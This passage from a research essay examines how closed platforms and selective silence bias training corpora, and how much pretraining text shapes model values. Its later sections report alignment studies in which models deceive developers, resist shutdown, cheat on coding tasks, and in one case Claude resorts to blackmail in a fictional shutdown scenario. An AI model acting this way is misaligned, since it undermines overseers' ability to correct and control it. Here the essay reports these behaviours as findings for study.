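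Academic and open projects have the least access to closed conversation. Few could pay $60 million a year for one website, and they have no platform or popular chatbot of their own. They work with the open-web sample, older archives and collections of chats such as WildChat. The archives still provide some conversation, including the Reddit discussions available to the Olmo 3 team. The gap is widest for recent conversation, and it will grow if Reddit and similar sites stay closed.

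This also limits what outsiders can find out about commercial models. Researchers can measure bias in FineWeb or C4 because they can read those corpora, but a company with a Reddit licence and millions of chat logs may have corrected some of those biases or added others. The change itself is also getting harder to study. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, to keep AI companies from scraping the copies. Longpre's audit of website restrictions and Dolezal's estimate of machine-written text both relied on that archive.

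## How selective silence distorts a sample of opinion

A company that licenses every post on a forum still doesn't get what members decided not to post. If people with one opinion keep quiet more often than people with another, even a complete copy of the forum misrepresents its members' opinions. Knowing who posts and who doesn't would be enough to calculate the error exactly, but the evidence about who keeps quiet is much less certain.

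### Three factors in the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

For a yes-or-no opinion, the average is the share of people who hold it.

- *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between holding the opinion and being in the sample. It is negative if people who hold the opinion are less likely to be in the sample, and zero if the opinion makes no difference. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.
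- *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The factor √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 10 when the sample covers 1% of people, 1 when it covers half, and 0 when it covers everyone.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion, a measure of how divided people are. If a share *p* of people hold the opinion, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is highest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly, and zero when everyone agrees.

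Because the formula is pure algebra, it holds however people entered the sample, so it applies to forum posts as well as polls. But it requires that people say what they think. Someone who posts the majority's view to fit in adds an error that the formula leaves out.

Researchers cannot calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because the sample leaves out everyone who did not take part. They also need an outside count, such as an election result.

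### Why a huge sample can be worth a few hundred people

Random selection keeps *ρ* close to zero. For a random sample of the 231 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, the typical magnitude of *ρ* would be about 0.00005. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, the correlation can be larger.

Meng guessed that all the polls from the last weeks of the 2016 campaign might together have reached 1% of those voters, or about 2.3 million people. Using a large election survey, he estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster so at about −0.005. To see the effect, suppose that half of voters support Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer compared with 1.05% of everyone else. His share among respondents is then 47.5%, 2.5 points too low. The formula gives an error of the same size, 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025.

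A random sample of 400 people also has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. But a pollster who mistook them for a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more certain of a wrong estimate.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election, using a survey of 60,000 people. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but the correlation for Trump voters was still −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Matching evidently did not remove the difference between Trump voters who answer surveys and those who don't.

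Chooi also calculated the size of the random sample that would be as informative as each state's sample. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were equivalent to one of 17. These figures include respondents who did not go on to vote, which probably makes the loss of information look worse than it was.

Vaccination records provide another outside count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, used them to check a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of vaccinated US adults by 17 percentage points. At one stage it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points.

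The same Facebook survey was even less accurate in India, where only 40% of adults were active on Facebook. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found an average error of 37 points and calculated that 25,000 weekly responses were typically as informative as two random ones. After weighting, 74% of the respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A carefully designed phone survey was also off by 14 points on average, so good design reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it.

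The writers in a web crawl, like the respondents in the Facebook survey, were not chosen at random. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) argues that views circulating widely online shape a model's output more than views people express offline, much as a poll misses anyone who isn't on its list of possible respondents. No published study appears to have measured *ρ* for an opinion in a training corpus, so nobody knows how large a random sample would be needed to estimate that opinion as accurately as the corpus does.

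*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that an analyst can avoid selection bias if a person's chance of being recorded depends only on things she can observe, such as age. She can't avoid it in the same way if that chance depends on the answer she is missing. The best-known theory of why people keep quiet describes this harder case.

### The spiral of silence on Reddit

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. It holds that people who believe they hold a minority view keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking. The theory allows for a "hard core" who speak up regardless.

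In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested the first step of this theory on Reddit. Because existing posts leave out whatever people kept to themselves, they had a language model propose controversial topics and asked members of two large subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) whether the topics belonged there. The final survey covered eleven topics, including abortion, affirmative action and military spending.

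Participants chose the side they agreed with and rated how far most members of the subreddit would agree. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their view and rated how likely they would be to post it from their main account. Zhao and colleagues counted any answer above 4 on a seven-point scale as willing to post.

People who believed they were in the minority were willing to post in 27.9% of cases. For majority views, the paper gives the willing share as 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. Averaged across topics, people were about twice as likely to post a majority view as a minority one. The ratio was about four for affirmative action, while for drone warfare people were slightly more willing to post the minority view.

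People also kept quiet about half the time when they thought most members agreed with them, so only the gap between that rate and the 72.1% is evidence of how being in a minority affects whether people speak up.

The survey is also small, with 439 responses from 58 people in the United States who belonged to twelve political subreddits. They reported what they would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they actually do. The "minority" category included cases where the participant thought most members were neutral. The team dropped 74 responses in which participants thought their own view should not be allowed on the subreddit, so the results leave out silence about views that people consider unacceptable.

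Participants were willing to upvote 53.3% of the minority views they would not post themselves. Upvoting lets them support a view anonymously, but it leaves no argument for a model to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the links posted in r/politics, a large subreddit for US political news, with how its members describe their politics. In 2022 and 2023, 74.4% of the links went to liberal-leaning outlets, but only 58.6% of the 218 active members surveyed called themselves liberal. If links reflect the politics of the people who post them, the average liberal member shared about twice as many as the average member who wasn't liberal.

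That ratio matches the survey's, but silence among the minority may not be the cause. A few enthusiasts could have posted most of the links, and Törnberg found that the most hostile partisans post the most about politics. Only 59.1% of the links went to outlets with a political rating, and people sometimes share articles from outlets they disagree with. The comparison is good evidence that the subreddit's content differs from its membership, but weak evidence about the cause.

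### Uniform and selective retreat

Suppose 600 members of a forum hold the majority view and 56% of them post it, while the other 400 hold the minority view and 28% of them post it. The forum then has 336 majority posters and 112 minority posters, so the minority makes up 40% of members but only 25% of posters. The two-to-one ratio between the posting rates comes from the Reddit survey, and the other numbers are invented.

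The table shows what happens if some or all of these people become half as likely to post.

| Who retreats | Majority posters | Minority posters | Minority share of posters | Error in points | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 336 | 112 | 25% | −15 | −0.276 |
| Everyone | 168 | 56 | 25% | −15 | −0.165 |
| Only the minority | 336 | 56 | 14.3% | −25.7 | −0.421 |
| Only the majority | 168 | 112 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

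When both groups retreat equally, the forum loses half its posters but its error stays at 15 points, just as the invented posts about doctors kept their proportions when half of each group left. When only the minority retreats, the forum loses just an eighth of its posters, but the minority's share drops to about 14%. Someone who only counted posters would think the uniform retreat had done four times as much damage.

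A retreat from public posting can also make a sample more accurate. If the majority becomes half as likely to post and the minority's posting rate stays the same, the minority's share of posters rises to 40%, which matches its share of the population.

A retreat is uniform in this sense only if every group's posting rate falls by the same proportion. If both rates fell by 14 percentage points, to 42% and 14%, the majority would lose a quarter of its posters and the minority would lose half, so the minority's share would fall to about 18%.

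In the next turn of the spiral, the minority alone might retreat. Its members see a forum where the minority seems to be 25% rather than 40%, and half of those who still speak up stop. The decline would be limited by the hard core, the members who would post whatever happened. If they made up 20 of the 400, the minority's apparent share could not fall below about 6% as long as the majority kept posting at the same rate.

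The example counts each poster once, but a training corpus contains more text from people who write more. If each majority poster writes two posts and each minority poster writes one, the minority's share of posts is 14%, even though nobody has gone quiet. In Meng's formula for weighted samples, which covers this case, the middle factor becomes √((1 − *f* + *C*²)/*f*), where *C* measures how unevenly the posters share the writing, and *ρ* then reflects how much each person writes.

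### Why the correlation shrinks but the error does not

Meng describes *ρ* as a measure of data quality. When everyone in the example retreats, *ρ* moves closer to zero, from −0.276 to −0.165, but the forum is no more accurate. The share of members who post, *f*, falls from 0.448 to 0.224, which raises the middle factor from 1.11 to 1.86 and exactly cancels the improvement in *ρ*.

For a yes-or-no opinion, Meng's equations simplify to a form that makes this easier to see:

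error = *d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*f*

Here *p* is the share of people who hold the opinion, and *d* is their posting rate minus everyone else's. If everyone posts half as often, *d* and *f* both halve, so the error stays the same. But if only the minority posts half as often, *d* widens from −0.28 to −0.42 and *f* falls only to 0.392, so the error grows.

The original 448 posters reflect the group's opinion about as accurately as a random sample of 11 members would. The same is true of the 224 who remain after both the majority and the minority retreat. If only the minority retreats, 392 posters remain, but they are only as accurate as a random sample of about 4.

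Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped to run the Facebook vaccine survey, criticise the use of *ρ* on related grounds in *Big data, big problems*, their reply to an early version of the paper by Bradley and colleagues. They showed that *ρ* can grow just because more people get vaccinated, even if every person's chance of responding stays the same. Comparing *ρ* between two dates therefore doesn't show whether the selection of respondents has become more biased.

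Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that Meng's formula applies only to averages, and that a biased survey can still be useful for other purposes. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the US states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did on 27 March 2021. Yang and colleagues found that the survey was equivalent to a larger random sample when they used it to estimate changes over time or differences between men and women.

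That defence works for trends only if the bias stays fairly steady, and selective retreat changes the bias. On the example forum, the minority view appears to fall from 25% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who treated successive crawls of the forum as a record of opinion would conclude that the view was dying out.

### How a language model differs from a poll

Unlike a poll, which estimates how many people hold a view, a language model learns to continue text differently for different sites, so it can still learn a view that is rare overall if that view is common on one of them. Zhao and colleagues found that opposition to abortion was a minority view on many of the subreddits they studied, including r/politics, but a majority view on r/conservative. Of their 58 participants, 54 were active in more than one subreddit, so some people who keep quiet in one may speak in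 another.

On a large forum, even 14% of the posts may be plenty of text for a model to learn the minority's arguments. A user can bring out a rarer view by supplying the right context. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which models' later answers followed the political stance requested in an earlier prompt.

Frequency matters more when the user gives no such cue. Suppose a model has learned that 25% of comments on a topic express the minority view, and that it chooses which view to express in a single step. If the program running the model always picks the most probable option, the minority view never appears. Many programs instead pick at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the minority view appears 10% of the time. If the model had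 learned 14% instead of 25%, the minority view would appear less than 3% of the time.

Real models spread an opinion over many words, and post-training changes the probabilities again, so these numbers only illustrate how a skew can grow. *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* (2024) argues that frequency is the main influence on which viewpoints a model represents, so majority views overshadow minority ones. This argument is plausible for questions without context, but it understates how much a prompt can change the answer.

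Selective silence can also distort what a model learns about the minority itself. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more willing to post opinions they held strongly. Suppose 100 of the forum's 400 minority members hold their view strongly and 70% of them post, while only 14% of the 300 milder members do. Then 70 strong believers and 42 milder members post, the same total of 112 as before. Strong believers are a quarter of the minority but 62.5% of its posters. A model asked to write as a typical member of the minority would probably sound more extreme than most of them are.

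### Rare speech and missing speech

If everyone becomes less likely to post by the same proportion, the expected share of each view does not change, but the rarest views can disappear from the sample. Suppose five of the forum's members have had an unusual reaction to a back operation, and each has a 28% chance of posting about it. The chance that none of them posts is 0.72^5, or about 19%. If everyone becomes half as likely to post, that chance rises to 0.86^5, or about 47%.

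Losing the last few posts that express a view does a different kind of damage from losing the same number of posts that express a common one. If the minority's posts fall from 112 to 56, a model can still learn what the minority thinks, and a developer who knew the true shares could in principle give those posts more weight. Reweighting cannot help if posts about the unusual reaction fall from one to none, because no posts about it remain.

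A model can partly fill such a gap by generalising. Suppose patients of small-town clinics stop complaining in public because they fear being recognised. The model can still write a believable complaint based on what patients of large hospitals have written. But it would probably miss details specific to small towns, such as meeting the doctor at the school gate the next morning. The complaint might also read so naturally that a user would not notice anything missing.

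An experience is less likely to be completely missing from the whole web than from one forum, because many more people could mention it. The risk is greatest when few people share the experience, or when everyone who shares it has the same reason to keep quiet.

### What old archives can preserve

Archived posts from before a retreat can correct part of the skew. If a corpus combines the example forum's posts from before and after the minority's retreat, 168 of its 840 posters, or 20%, belong to the minority. That is above the newer crawl's 14% but only half the true 40%.

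An archive of posts records what people thought when they wrote them. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that models trained on older text may pick up outdated norms and values. As the archive ages, it becomes harder to tell whether new posts differ from old ones because people have changed their minds or because different people are willing to speak.

An archive and a new crawl can even give similar figures and both be wrong. Suppose 200 of the example forum's majority members adopt the minority view, so that 600 of the 1,000 now hold it. They still believe they are outnumbered, because that is how the forum looks, so only 14% of them post. The other 400 members post at the old rate of 56%. The former minority view now has 84 of the 308 posters, or 27%. Its share in the archive is 25%, so comparing the two sources suggests that opinion has barely moved, when support has risen from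 40% to 60%.

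## How much pretraining text shapes a model's values

Selective silence leaves errors in a corpus, but these matter to users of a finished assistant only if they persist through post-training. Experiments show that pretraining text can change a model's opinions and behaviour, but their results differ on how much of the change lasts. None has tested how a model's values change when ordinary public conversation is missing from its training data.

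### Further training on partisan text

In an early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on political text. They trained each version on one of six collections: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text, from either news sites or Reddit. To study ordinary partisan writing, they filtered out posts that looked hateful.

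They then tested the models on the political compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the team left a gap after each statement and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed. The answers gave each model a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

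The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text, but most of the shifts were small. The main exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

Training on Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. However, the Reddit average may come largely from one large change. If the difference holds for newer models, losing forum posts could affect a model's social opinions more than losing journalism would.

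Some of the difference remained after further training for a specific task. Feng's team fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 at detecting hate speech against Black people, and the version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the first version scored 85.1 and the second scored 86.9.

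These models were trained on text chosen for its politics, in the last stage of their training. Real changes in the web are much milder. The partisan share of FineWeb, for example, rose by only about three percentage points between 2020 and 2025, which suggests an even smaller effect on a model's opinions. But Feng's team suspected that the shifts were small partly because the extra training was short compared with the original pretraining. A change throughout pretraining might have a larger effect.

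### Political opinion in corpora and models

Another approach is to compare the opinions in a corpus with those of a model trained on it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data overlap very little. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used two language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

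| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

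Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was greatest in the post-training data. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher than measured because, on a test set of news articles, the labelling method recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

The team also measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, the environment and social welfare. For a dataset, the score on each issue was:

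stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support stronger environmental protection and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To score the models, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to each model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

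Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it trained on, the model's stances and those in the dataset had an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3's stances already had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its pretraining corpus before any post-training. Pythia had the weakest correlation, 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

These correlations don't show that the text caused the opinions, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Each is based on only eight data points, so the uncertainty is large. For example, Falcon's correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

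The pretraining corpora also resemble one another so closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would match almost any of them. If two corpora correlate at 0.96, a model that correlates at 0.92 with the one it trained on must correlate at 0.77 or more with the one it has never seen.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the stances. If a model's position on every issue were a tenth as strong as its corpus's, the correlation would still be 1. The results therefore can't show how far a model's opinions would move if the balance of its corpus changed.

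Different teams built the corpora from different sources with different filters, yet all of them leaned the same way on all eight issues. Moderate changes in what developers collect may therefore have little effect on which way a corpus leans politically overall. They can still change how strongly it leans, since The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from Olmo's two corpora on foreign policy and economic policy.

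This reassurance has limits. All these corpora draw on a web that most large sites still left open to crawlers, and RefinedWeb's crawls end in June 2023, just before sites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers. Losing a particular group of speakers may also affect a model differently from filtering the same web in different ways. About 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 were politically neutral, so we can learn little about how people talk to a friend in pain by comparing political stances.

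### The alignment prior

The strongest evidence that pretraining text changes a model's behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. It studied misaligned behaviour, such as an AI system deceiving its developers or resisting being shut down. The web is full of stories and warnings about such systems, and a pretrained model might draw on them when it continues a text as "an AI assistant".

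The team calls this starting point the alignment prior, meaning the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when asked to act as a given character. Similarly, a model asked to continue a thread on the patient's forum as a sympathetic stranger draws on how strangers behaved in its training text.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For another model, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as invented news stories and film plots, which showed AI systems behaving badly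 for one model and well for the other.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The team based 2,671 of them on articles and similar material, and wrote the synthetic documents to match, nearly 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for them, to see whether the effect would spread.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
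|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, whereas the effect of the misaligned examples was small and did not carry over. Removing text about AI also helped, which shows that the absence of one kind of writing can change how a model behaves.

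All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after, so about 70% of it remained.

After post-training, the model pretrained with misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, with or without the added instruction. The team suggests that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. However, when the team added such examples only near the end of base training, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

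When the aligned examples were added only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model misbehaved 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. A small amount of text added late in pretraining can therefore work almost as well as a much larger amount spread throughout, and developers choose what goes into those last stages.

The team trained each model only once, using about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips per run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The questions offered only two answers, and the team did not use the reinforcement learning on reasoning that leading developers now use. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. Pretraining may have had a strong effect partly because post-training did little to address the behaviour being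 tested.

This evidence is hard to apply to closed channels, mainly because all the added and removed text was about AI. A model can learn how an assistant behaves directly from a story about an AI system that accepts being shut down. If it learns how people treat each other from a thread about back pain, it would still have to apply this to its own role as an assistant. Nobody has measured how readily models do this.

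### When post-training replaces earlier values

Supervised fine-tuning can quickly change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training, and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps.

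Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, had a different effect. Neutral answers barely increased, while answers supporting immigration rose by 15 points. The opinions in the model's answers therefore depended on the fine-tuning data. WildChat's users were human, but the answers came from GPT-3.5 and tended not to take sides. A model trained on these conversations learns GPT-3.5's opinions along with the users' questions.

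Preference training usually had less effect on the model's opinions. In common datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same position, so the model gets little signal to change its own. When Bhatia's team built pairs of answers that disagreed, preference training did change the model's opinions. They didn't vary the pretraining text, so the study can't show how much of a finished model's opinions come from pretraining.

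Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its own data, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained models on mixtures in which one group supplied anything from none to all of the answers, and calculated:

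agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that matched its training mixture would score 0.7 if group 1 supplied 70% of the training answers. Models that answered directly scored further from 0.5 than the mixture did. The effect remained when scores were based on the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely one, so it isn't just a result of always picking the top answer. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the mixture.

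Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences they had created, and the result depended on the training method. They started with versions of one model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to about 0.5. Preference training on a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they had started, and for some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance. However, these preferences came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and preferences from pretraining may be harder or easier to remove.

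A few examples can outweigh a large body of documents when they directly contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models assigned trading crews in an invented world, either by a fair-allocation charter or by lowest cost. One model first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which both approaches led to the same choice. In later cases where the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

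Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers still described the rules correctly and favoured following them over making a profit about as often as before. Asking a model about its values can therefore miss a large change in what it does.

An invented charter is probably easier to override than norms that appear in millions of human conversations, so the 2% figure may not apply to ordinary pretraining. The team also ran most conditions only once. But the result still shows that token count is a poor measure of influence.

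### Where pretraining still shows

The two companies that have published the most relevant tests on their own models reached different conclusions. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, researchers used 230,000 of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* to train a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one version on documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on documents about misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

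On the multiple-choice scenarios, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. In more realistic chats, the two versions trained on documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the one trained on none. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

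Anthropic's results were more favourable to pretraining-style text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to shut it down. At the time, Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the scenario it was an agent with access to email. They concluded that Claude had probably fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. In a related test, the same model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

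Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. In other work at Anthropic, models were trained on 41 million tokens of documents and then fine-tuned on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, they did better than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

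The companies' results may differ because of the reinforcement learning that followed training on the documents. Kutasov's team rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with the documents. The companies also used different documents, models and tests, so this is only a plausible guess.

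In most of these experiments, post-training tends to decide a model's behaviour in situations like those in its examples, and pretraining has more influence elsewhere, though that influence is uneven. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples, one model that had read about them followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't.

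Developers are unlikely to write training examples for every ordinary situation, such as replying to someone whose doctor dismissed her pain. A change in public conversation could therefore affect an assistant's manner in those situations more than its answers on abortion or immigration, which developers watch closely. But good post-training also improves behaviour in situations its examples don't cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The better post-training generalises, the less an assistant's behaviour depends on pretraining.

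A model's picture of what people are like may be harder to correct in post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Post-trained versions of Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 did consistently worse than their base models, across sizes and training methods. So an assistant could give balanced answers about a topic and still be wrong about how many people hold each view. For that kind of error, the pretraining corpus may matter more than studies of models' own opinions suggest.

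### The missing experiment

Some of the models needed to test the effect of losing public conversation already exist. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on 25 versions of common corpora, including Dolma with and without its Reddit posts. The largest models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, with three runs per corpus version from different random starting points. *DataDecide* scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but not on opinions or values. The models are public, so other researchers could now compare the opinions and values of those trained with and without Reddit.

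Reddit supplies about 80 billion tokens of Dolma, according to *OLMo* (2024). The version of Dolma that Magnusson's team used has 2.3 trillion tokens, so if they sampled it evenly, a run of 100 billion tokens would include roughly 3.5 billion from Reddit. That share, about 3.5%, is larger than the 1% of synthetic text that changed behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, although Reddit posts are far less focused on a single subject.

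In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) came close to running the missing experiment, though with a different approach. They took FineWeb-Edu and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of its tokens. They then pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without those sites. The average score on general knowledge was 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

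Fan's team thinks that other sites fill the gap by republishing articles and repeating the same facts. But although a model can learn a fact from a few surviving pages, it can't learn from them how common an opinion is. FineWeb-Edu also contains relatively little conversation to begin with, and the team did not test the models' values.

A proper test would need to separate the loss of conversation in general from the loss of particular speakers. Researchers could start with a corpus rich in forum threads and comments, label the posts by the view or experience they express, and make four versions:

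- **Complete:** all the conversation stays in.
- **Uniform loss:** a random fifth of the posts on each topic disappears.
- **Selective loss:** the same number of posts disappears, but all of them express the less common view.
- **No conversation:** all the threads and comments disappear.

If 250 of the 1,000 posts on a topic express the less common view, selective loss would cut that view's share from 25% to about 6%. Repeating some of the remaining posts would bring both reduced versions back to 1,000 posts without changing the shares. Any difference between the resulting models would then come from whose posts were lost, not from the amount of conversation. In the version with no conversation, other web pages would replace the posts.

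The topics should include everyday experiences as well as politics. For complaints about doctors, for example, researchers could test each model's picture of people by asking how patients usually feel about their care, and test its advice by asking what a patient should do if her doctor ignores her pain. They could also measure how well each model predicts real posts that the missing speakers wrote and that were not in any model's training data.

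Every model would then go through identical post-training, with tests before and after each stage. To see whether the effect lasts, researchers could calculate:

share retained = difference between models after post-training / difference before

They would need to do this separately for topics that the post-training examples cover and topics that the examples omit. If the retained share were near zero on both, the loss of public conversation would matter mainly to people who use base models. If it were high only on the omitted topics, developers would know to check those topics for problems. The post-training should include reinforcement learning on reasoning, because OpenAI's results suggest that it can erase differences that survive simpler methods.

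Each version would also need several runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that the benchmark scores of otherwise identical models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With three runs per version, a difference of less than about 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Answers about opinions may vary even more.

Twelve runs at the scale of *Alignment Pretraining* would take about 240,000 H100 GPU-hours. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so twelve runs with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens each would take about 6,300. Models this small may not answer questions reliably, but researchers could still compare the probabilities the models assign to different answers. A clear difference would justify training larger models, but a null result might only mean that the models were too small.

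Even the full experiment could remove only conversation that people were once willing to have in public, so it could not show what a model would learn from things they have said only in private.

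## What private talk contains and whether alignment needs it

Few outsiders can read private conversations, so researchers know little about what a model would learn from them. Some researchers have compared what the same people say to wide and narrow audiences. This is more useful than comparing, say, Twitter users with WhatsApp users, because those may be different kinds of people.

### The same people in front of different audiences

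*Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi et al., 2023) compares Facebook status updates and text messages from 120 US adults. On Facebook, people wrote more about leisure, presented themselves more and expressed more opinions. Their text messages had more words such as "yes", "thanks", "can" and "you", because people texted mostly to make plans and keep in touch.

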